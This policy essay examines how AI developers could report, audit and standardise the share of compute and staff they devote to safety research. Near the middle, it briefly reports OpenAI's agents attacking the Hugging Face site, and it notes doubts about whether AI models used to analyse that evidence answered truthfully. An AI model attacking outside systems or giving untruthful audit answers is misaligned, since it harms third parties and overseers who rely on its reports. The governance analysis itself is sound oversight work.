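**Logging.** The company keeps the job database described earlier. Each entry records the chips and hours used, along with details that depend on the type of job.

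| Type of job | Who ran it | What else the log records |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and the jobs and agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The internal user's access key | The same, plus any R&D jobs it launched |
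| Monitoring | The monitor's owner | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and the jobs it watches |

The log would omit transcripts for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company doesn't keep their prompts and answers. For these customers, an auditor could see which model ran and how much text it processed, but not what it did. A company could disguise some of its own research as traffic from such customers, so an auditor should check that the customers exist and paid for their usage.

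Each monitoring entry refers to the jobs being monitored, so a reader checking a safety pledge can separate the classifiers that screen customers' requests from the monitors on internal agents and decide which to count.

**Classification.** AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work, under the strict definition discussed earlier, and everything else. AI would presumably do most of the sorting, because a frontier developer runs too many jobs for people to read. Even a small error rate could distort the result. If capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute and other research takes 4 percent, an AI reviewer that misclassifies 3 percent of the capabilities work adds 1.9 percentage points to the apparent share of other research. Human reviewers should therefore concentrate on the jobs that AI has labelled as safety.

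METR has already had to rely on AI to read records on a large scale. When it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence and still had doubts about whether the models' answers were truthful. Deciding what an experiment was for usually takes less reading than reconstructing an attack, but a compute audit would have to cover the whole company repeatedly.

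**Disclosure.** The company publishes its totals, perhaps every two weeks, ideally through a channel that punishes false statements. Each report would also contain:

- an overview of how the company made the estimate and how the auditor checked it
- possible mistakes, discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate
- the ratios for converting between types of chip
- descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute

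The random sample can catch relabelling with little effort. If a tenth of the compute that the company puts outside capabilities is actually capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects exposes it is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 percent. If only 2 percent is mislabelled, the chance is 45 percent with one report and 95 percent with five. This assumes that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description. If they recognise only half of them, the 96 percent chance falls to 79 percent. It also assumes that the auditor draws the sample, because a company that drew its own could redraw until it got a favourable one.

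The sample would also help with a weakness of VCAD, which is less suited to checking safety pledges because work outside capabilities can include projects unrelated to safety, such as a billing assistant. Suppose 21 of the 30 sampled projects are safety research. Because a project's chance of being sampled is proportional to its compute, about 70 percent of the compute in this category went to safety, give or take 16 percentage points. If the category takes 4 percent of the company's compute, safety research takes between 2.1 and 3.5 percent.

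An outside auditor can check the company's report by picking jobs that the log labels as safety, reading their code and asking their owners what the results were for. This finds false labels but not jobs missing from the log. To find missing jobs, the auditor has to pick chips and times at random and ask for the matching log entries. If 1 percent of GPU-hours have no entry, a random sample of 300 GPU-hours has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

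An auditor can sample only the chips it knows about. To find a data centre the company never mentioned, it would need the company's rental contracts, chip purchases and electricity bills, or help from the company's suppliers. Epoch AI's public estimates are only a rough cross-check. Its range for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is so wide that, if the central estimate is right, the company could have left a fifth of its compute out of its records and still reported a total within the range.

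Interviews are another way to find hidden work. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify compute allocation if the government imposed harsh penalties, though the group would still prefer auditors with access to the company's systems.

### Where misreporting could come from

Dean and Larsen list seven "attacks", or ways to subvert the reports. They worry most about outside compute and misclassified research, partly because both can happen without anyone meaning to deceive.

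The AI Futures Project's August proposal gives an example of outside compute. A developer could have another company generate training data on that company's chips and send back the best of it. The data makes the developer's models more capable, but the compute used to generate it never appears in the developer's log. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute uses 6 for safety and 15 to generate training data. If it buys the data instead and rents 15 fewer units, safety's share rises from 6 to 7.1 percent, although safety researchers get no more compute. The developer may have bought the data only because the supplier was cheaper.

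A developer can also train on its customers' conversations with its models. VCAD would count that traffic separately from other customer use. The August proposal would go further and have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy data that outside AI systems generated.

Misclassified research is a bigger danger for a safety pledge, because staff who know the target can decide doubtful cases in the company's favour. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state that the company isn't using outside compute in this way or misclassifying capabilities work. An employee who knew otherwise could then point to a specific false sentence.

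Even with better reporting, executives could still lie, or a group of employees could hide work from them. Dean and Larsen expect the reports to reduce the second risk, because a chief executive and board who have to publish the figures would order their own checks to make sure of them.

### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a company forced to give up most of its capabilities research would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. No developer has set up VCAD yet, so this figure hasn't been tested in practice. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. Lifland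 rates confidence in the broader case for VCAD as "medium".

Whether a 6 percent error is small enough depends on whether it means 6 percent of all compute or 6 percent of the reported figure. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capabilities work falls from 66 to 20 percent of all compute. An error of 6 percentage points would leave little doubt that such a company had slowed down. The same error would be far too large for most safety pledges, because a company that reported 10 percent could have delivered anything from 4 to 16 percent. If the error were 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share would be between 9.4 and 10.6 percent.

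A safety pledge probably creates less pressure to cheat than a slowdown does, since the company gives up a smaller part of its research. The error in its reported figures might therefore be smaller. But if the company reports a share just above its target, even a small error can change the verdict on whether it kept its pledge.

### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal avoids most of the need to classify compute use as safety or capabilities work. The government would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish the results of everything they ran on it, along with most of the code. They could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits. Nothing would physically stop a company from running capabilities experiments on this compute, but the company would have little reason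 to, since it would bear the full cost and share the benefits with all its competitors.

The auditor would mostly check that the company had published each experiment, rather than decide whether it was about safety. The auditor would still have to measure the compute, because a paper doesn't show how many chips the experiment used.

The rule discourages capabilities research but doesn't ensure that safety research is good. A company could fill its quota with large, repetitive experiments that nobody needs, or with work that improves its products but that it doesn't mind sharing.

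Too much openness could also make the research less useful. If researchers have to publish all their code, the company may not let them use its newest algorithms, and they would then study systems unlike the ones it sells. The proposal therefore allows exceptions that the company agrees to in advance, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to approve more redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any progress in capabilities.

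The AI Futures Project is unsure about the best balance. It suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, which it considers tolerable even if all of it effectively went to capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until the research seemed to help safety without helping capabilities too much, and then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent.

Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards helps attackers, and the detailed results of a biological weapons test could show them which steps a model can help with. Researchers could presumably ask the auditors for permission to withhold such findings, but the auditors would then have to judge whether that work was really about safety, which the rule was meant to avoid.

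For a voluntary pledge, the best approach may be for the company to publish whatever is safe to share and have an auditor classify the rest. Publishing takes researchers' time, since they have to tidy their code and write up even failed experiments, but it lets people outside the company use the results, which an audit report does not.

### What exists in December 2026

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others. This is a large change from 2025, when METR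 reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Anthropic's plan nominally covers resource allocation, because the evaluators are supposed to monitor the measurements in its September post. However, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes Accenture's work as testing models and their safeguards, and checking whether models behave as intended. It doesn't mention compute. METR's November assessment was about how much AI was speeding up research. None of the evaluators appears to have published a check of the share of resources Anthropic devotes to safety.

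One obstacle is that Anthropic says compute is too commercially sensitive to discuss fully in public. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions to the November assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But the percentage of compute that goes to safety doesn't reveal how many chips the company has, so Anthropic could let an auditor publish that percentage and its margin of error while keeping total compute secret.

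Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for this kind of evaluation. For Anthropic, the minimum would average $200 million a year, or about 1 percent of what it was recently spending on compute and infrastructure. The announcement is close to a resource pledge because it gives an amount and a period, but "expect" is weaker than a promise, and "building capacity" could cover many things.

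The other new development is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Accord originally had no dates, but in early December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

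- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these commitments mentions compute or spending. The promise to form a safety team commits staff but gives no number, so a company could keep it with three people. The auditors also have no deadline to finish their work. A company could ask its auditor to check how much compute goes to safety, but the commitments don't require it to. Anyone who hears that a developer has "passed an external audit" in 2027 should find out what the auditor examined.

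### Independence and access

Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, yet it is paying its own evaluator, Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company acknowledged the problem and said pooled or government funding would be better. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow professional standards and legal rules on independence. Anthropic says no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

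In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges doesn't think METR could check Anthropic the way a regulator checks a bank.

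The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A company that can end an auditor's access can do so just before the auditor finds something embarrassing. A multi-year contract that required public notice if either side ended it early would discourage this. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows a subtler kind of dependence. Hall and Thompson recount that METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for permission to process more tokens per minute, so the company under investigation controlled how fast the investigators could read.

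Social ties matter less if someone else can repeat the audit. A second auditor can recount the GPU-hours from the same log, whereas a judgement about how dangerous a model is depends much more on who makes it. An accounting firm could also check that the compute totals are complete while safety researchers check the labels.

The August proposal lists other possible auditors. The government could certify independent organisations, much as it approves the bodies that accredit colleges. It could instead set up its own agency, which might need an act of Congress to compel audits. Staff from rival developers would be good at recognising capabilities work relabelled as safety and would have a strong motive to report it, but they would see their competitor's research.

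The proposal also ranks the levels of access an auditor might have. The last column of the table below applies that ranking to a claim about the share of compute used for safety.

| Access | What the auditor could establish |
|---|---|
| Public information only | Whether the company's total compute is plausible |
| Answers to a set of questions | Whether the company's account is consistent |
| An employee's access to company systems | Whether sampled jobs match their labels |
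| A place inside the company | How staff decide doubtful cases |
| Direct measurement, for example with devices that record network traffic | Whether jobs are missing from the log |

### How sure the auditor has to be

Accountants distinguish two main levels of assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit together, then reports that nothing suggested the company's figure was materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests the underlying records in much more detail and states that the figure is correct in all material respects, though this is not a guarantee. An auditor can also carry out a list of checks chosen by the client and report the results without giving an opinion.

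Whether an error is material depends on how close the reported figure is to the pledge. If a company promised 10 percent and reports 14, an auditor can tolerate an error of up to 4 percentage points, and limited assurance may be enough. If it reports 10.3 percent, an error of more than 0.3 points could mean it missed the pledge, so readers should want reasonable assurance. Even then, the auditor can only confirm that the company applied its own definition of safety correctly, and that definition might include customer support.

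### Whether it can be done

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that many people want to control the speed of AI development but nobody knows how that would work or be enforced. Dean and Larsen's proposal, published a day earlier, is one attempt at an answer, which they hope others will quickly turn into something workable.

The technology is also in doubt. Researchers are developing ways to check what chips are doing without relying on the company's log. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, tests whether the electric current a chip draws matches a reference recording for the job the company declared. If the reference recording is corrupt, the method can fail without raising an alarm. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that technical tools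 for verifying a treaty aren't ready to use. IFP recommends that the US build a fully verifiable data centre and fund more research.

The AI Futures Project replies that these tools matter most for agreements between countries, because a government could tamper with chips and data centres. It expects auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, to be enough for domestic rules. This seems right for safety pledges, because even a perfect measurement of what a chip did wouldn't show why someone ran the experiment.

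Evan Hubinger, whose ideas inspired the publish-everything proposal, would rather slow AI development by restricting which models a company can use internally than by moving compute away from capabilities research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) reply that they judge limits on compute to be about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Lifland argues that restricting models would need something like VCAD anyway, because a company could run a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. Checking a pledge of compute depends even more on measurement, because there is no other way to confirm the amount.

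The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government try out these methods before any rule depends on them. A trial could also replace the estimated error rate with a measured one. Someone other than the auditor could plant 50 mislabelled jobs in the log, some large and some small, and count how many the auditor finds.

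## Standard reporting and pledges that can be checked

Even if an auditor confirms that developers' figures are accurate, they are hard to compare when each developer picks its own unit, base and definition of safety. Accounting rules make profits comparable across companies, but no such rule covers safety resources. Developers could include safety figures in several kinds of report that they already publish or may soon have to publish.

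### Where a developer could report

| Place | What the developer must say about safety resources | Who sees it | What can follow from a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary web page | Nothing | Everyone | Action for deceiving consumers, or under SB 53 if the statement concerns catastrophic risk |
| Safety framework under California's SB 53 | Nothing specific, but the company must follow what it writes | Everyone, apart from redacted parts | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
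| EU Code of Practice | How it manages the allocation, without set figures | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for a misleading answer to a formal request |
| US securities filings | Nothing, unless investors would consider it important | Everyone | Lawsuits by investors and penalties from the SEC |
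| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | No resource figures in the sponsors' summary | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text, though knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime |

A web page is the quickest place to start reporting on a pledge. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists steps the company has taken and the outside commitments each one relates to. For example, it links the company's certification under an international standard for managing AI to the promises developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. A resource pledge could have an entry there with the latest figure. Because the company can edit or delete the page, a checker should save dated copies. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) might be a steadier place for the figure, since the company has said it will publish the report every year.

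SB 53 doesn't require a budget in the safety framework, but a company that includes a pledge there has to keep it. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing compute disclosures in the framework first, then moving them as soon as possible to financial reports or to a regulation strong enough to deter violations. The small penalty under SB 53 supports their advice. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to You, so a $1 million penalty would equal about 13 minutes of that spending.

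A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic issued five versions of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), between February and July of that year. It calls this policy voluntary and has a separate document for complying with SB 53. A checker therefore has to find out which document contains a pledge before assuming the law protects it.

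The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring companies to disclose their safety resources. A company's management must oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing a model's most serious risks. These include "human resources", "financial resources", "access to information and knowledge" and "computational resources". The Code sets no amounts, so "appropriate" could mean ten researchers or a thousand, and long-term alignment research may not be covered. But an official could reasonably ask a company how much it allocated and why it thought that was enough. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine for a misleading answer would be $1.5 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

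For many companies, false statements carry the most serious consequences when they appear in securities filings. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later reports, they generally have to show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless. A company could argue that no investor cares whether safety gets 3 or 5 percent of its compute, but that is harder to argue if it has advertised the figure. Liability also makes lawyers cautious, so a company might write that it "expects" to fund safety research and leave out the number.

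Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. They drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The sponsors' summary lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since revised the bill, and Congress has not passed it. Adding a resource report would be fairly simple, because the bill already provides for auditors.

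A federal law could also make checking harder if it overrode SB 53 without requiring anything similar. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state law.

### What people have asked developers to disclose

The Future of Life Institute asks about safety staff in its survey, but none of the main recommendations in its 2026 index is for a developer to publish its safety compute, staff or budget. The closest is its advice to xAI to "build a substantial safety team", which doesn't specify a size. The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It could add a standard resource report to its recommendations and grade companies on whether they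 publish one.

Three of the measures that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 are relevant here:

- **Headcount:** the number of AI researchers on each team, leaving out business staff and people who build products on top of existing models.
- **Compute distribution:** the operations used for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for internal inference and for serving customers.
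- **Capital share:** compute costs as a percentage of all R&D spending.

The compute distribution has no safety category. A safety team's work could appear under evaluation, experiments or internal inference, and a reader could not separate it from other teams' work. Companies would have to divide each category into safety, mixed-purpose and other work before anyone could use the distribution to check a pledge.

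Chan and colleagues consider compute distribution highly sensitive and capital share moderately so. They suggest that governments collect data on both confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Publishing only totals would protect companies, but it would not help anyone check a single company's promise. If five developers of equal size devoted an average of 5 percent of their resources to safety, one that had promised 10 percent could have delivered anything from nothing to 25 percent.

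Several other proposals would require the same kind of job records as a safety report, so a company could produce several reports from one log. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Dean and Larsen would standardise the conversion between chips and the line between capabilities work and everything else. Anthropic's September post discussed reserving compute for safety as one way to influence the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes.

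### A minimum report

The report below would give outsiders enough information to judge most pledges. The company and its figures are invented. The company had an average of 1 million H100-equivalents over the three months the report covers.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | H100-equivalent hours, with the conversion ratio for each chip |
| Base | All installed compute, including idle chips: 2.2 billion hours |
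| Period | 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Classification rule | A published rule with borderline cases, by stated purpose, using project plans written before the work began |
| Mixed-purpose work | 55 million hours (2.5%), not in the safety total |
| Safety total | 66 million hours (3.0%), with a range of 2.8 to 3.2% |
| Staff | 120 full-time equivalents out of 2,000 technical staff (6%) |
| Money | $36 million in pay and $132 million in compute, plus $10 million in outside grants |
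| Changes since the last report | One project moved from safety to mixed-purpose work. Last quarter's total was 3.4%, or 3.1% under the new rule |
| Verifier | Name, who pays it, what it tested, how many errors it found and what it could not see |

The company would report safeguard classifiers and internal monitoring on another line.

Suppose the company had promised 5 percent of its compute to safety research. If the pledge excluded mixed-purpose work, the company broke it, because even the top of the range is 3.2 percent. If the pledge included such work, the total is 5.5 percent, and the company kept its pledge as long as the error in that figure was no more than half a percentage point. Readers who disagree with the company's definition can therefore still judge whether it kept the pledge.

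The line for changes also keeps readers from misreading the fall in safety's share from 3.4 percent in the previous report to 3.0 percent in this one. Most of that fall comes from moving one project. Under the same rule in both reports, the share fell by only 0.1 points.

METR's assessment of Anthropic included a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also had the right to say whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. A verifier of safety figures should have the same right, so that readers know when they are relying entirely on the verifier's word.

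Quarterly reports would probably be frequent enough for a resource pledge, because a safety team that gets too little compute for two weeks can still catch up. Dean and Larsen suggest reports every two weeks because they want to detect a company that speeds up its capabilities research, which could matter within weeks.

### OpenAI's pledge, redrafted

OpenAI's 2023 announcement did not make clear how much compute the percentage applied to, when the compute would be provided or what work would count. The version below follows the reading closest to the announcement's text, which is a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, set aside throughout four years. OpenAI has not published that total, so the 80,000 and the baseline figures are invented. The staff target, baseline and consequence were not in the announcement.

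| Field | Redrafted promise |
|---|---|
| Unit | H100-equivalent hours that researchers can use |
| Base | The 80,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI was running on 5 July 2023, excluding chips on order |
| Quantity | One fifth of the base, or 16,000 H100-equivalents, which is 140 million hours a year |
| Period | 5 July 2023 to 4 July 2027. OpenAI may move up to a quarter of a year's 140 million hours to the next year |
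| Recipient | At least half to the Superalignment team or a named successor, and the rest to any team doing qualifying work |
| Classification rule | Research on controlling AI much more capable than people. Safety work on current products does not count |
| Mixed-purpose work | Reported separately and not counted |
| Safety total | Reported every quarter with a range. The low end must reach the target |
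| Staff | At least 40 full-time equivalents by July 2024 |
| Money | No separate target. At $3 an hour, the compute is worth $420 million a year |
| Changes | OpenAI may not loosen the rule. If it clarifies a case, it recalculates earlier figures |
| Verifier | A named auditor with access to the job log until the final report. OpenAI must announce any early end to the contract |
| Baseline | The previous alignment team used 10 million hours in the year before. OpenAI's earlier budget gave this work 40 million for the first year |
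| Consequence | OpenAI pays outside safety researchers $3 for each missing hour, from money held by an independent trustee |

Suppose the log showed that researchers had received 55 million hours by July 2024. OpenAI could have moved 35 million of the 140 million hours to the second year, so it would have had to deliver at least 105 million in the first. It would have fallen 50 million hours short and owed $150 million. Closing the Superalignment team in May 2024 would not have ended the promise, because OpenAI would have had to name a successor and keep the auditor.

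A fixed price gives the company a reason to deliver. H100 rental prices fell to a little over $2 an hour during 2024, so paying $3 for each missing hour would have cost more than renting the chips. OpenAI might still have paid if it couldn't get more chips and valued its existing ones at more than $3 an hour, but then outside researchers would have received the money.

Even this version would soon have added nothing, because OpenAI was growing fast. If its compute grew fourfold a year and alignment research would have kept its share without the pledge, the baseline would rise from 40 million hours in the first year to 160 million in the second, exceeding the promised 140 million. To keep adding resources, OpenAI would have had to promise a share of its compute as it grew, which was more than it offered.

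### Secrecy and cost

Developers would object, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment, that competitors could learn from the report. A full breakdown of R&D compute could reveal, for example, that a company had moved most of its effort to a new stage of training. The minimum report is less revealing because it doesn't divide capabilities work into stages. It includes the total, but Epoch AI already publishes estimates of that total for the largest developers.

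A company could publish the total late. If its fleet grows fourfold a year, a figure published after six months describes a fleet half the current size. The auditor could still report any shortfall to the board immediately, so that safety researchers don't have to wait six months for the missing compute.

A company could also publish bands instead of exact shares, as long as one band starts at the promised share. A company that promised 10 percent could report "5 to 10" or "10 to 15", but a band of 5 to 15 would not show whether it had kept its pledge. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires. They must describe and justify the redaction as far as they can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

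Companies could instead report only to the government. In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework for federal reviews of their models, and the administration does not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). If a company reported its safety resources privately to the government, officials could check its pledge, but the public would learn the result only if officials announced it. An agency could publish whether the pledge was kept without releasing the figures.

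Companies also change their minds about what they have to keep secret. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text, in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own in December. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs "rarely share this kind of data". The first developer to publish a full resource report may likewise make it easier for others to follow.

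Standard reporting should cost a large developer relatively little. Chan and colleagues expect that frontier companies already track compute carefully to plan and control costs, so most of the extra work is classifying it. If that took ten people at $1.2 million each, it would cost $12 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of the almost $40 billion a year that Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure. Ten people would be a heavy burden for a company with only four safety staff, so smaller developers could report once a year and have an auditor check only their largest projects.

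### Waste, and companies that stop promising

A pledge to give safety a fixed share of compute can encourage waste. Suppose a safety team that uses 10 percent of its company's compute finds a way to run the same experiments with half as much. Its share falls to 5 percent, and the company breaks a pledge of 10 percent by becoming more efficient. Managers could avoid breaking the pledge by ignoring the improvement or running experiments that nobody needs.

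The redraft counts the compute that researchers can use, which removes the penalty for efficiency. The company should still report how much the researchers used. It could lend any spare chips to outside safety researchers and count those hours towards the pledge. Short descriptions of randomly chosen projects would help outsiders notice obvious padding, though none of this guarantees good research.

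A harder problem is that companies may stop making pledges if they have to keep them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to unilaterally pause development near certain danger levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that it would fall behind if it slowed down and others didn't. Anthropic also argued that the old policy had created perverse incentives. Giving safety a few percent of compute costs much less than a pause, but a company could still argue that doing so would make it fall behind.

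Losing a pledge that nobody can check does little harm, though staff can sometimes cite even a vague promise when managers want to cut their budget. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of losing pledges by requiring the report from every large developer while leaving pledges voluntary. Every large developer would then have to publish its share, so none could avoid scrutiny by staying silent, and making a pledge would add only the duty to meet its target.

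Dean and Larsen expect verification to encourage some commitments. If a company can prove that it is slowing down, its competitors and the public can trust it, which could start a "race to the top". The same could happen with safety resources, at least among companies that want customers or recruits to see them as responsible.

Standard reports would also let companies make conditional promises that outsiders can check. A developer could promise 5 percent whatever happens, and 10 percent in any year after at least two named competitors reported 8 percent or more. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers worry that conditions like this encourage a race to the bottom, so the promise needs an unconditional minimum. The company could also reserve the right to withdraw with six months' notice and a published reason. Safety researchers would then have time to finish their experiments, and everyone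 else would know when the promise ended.
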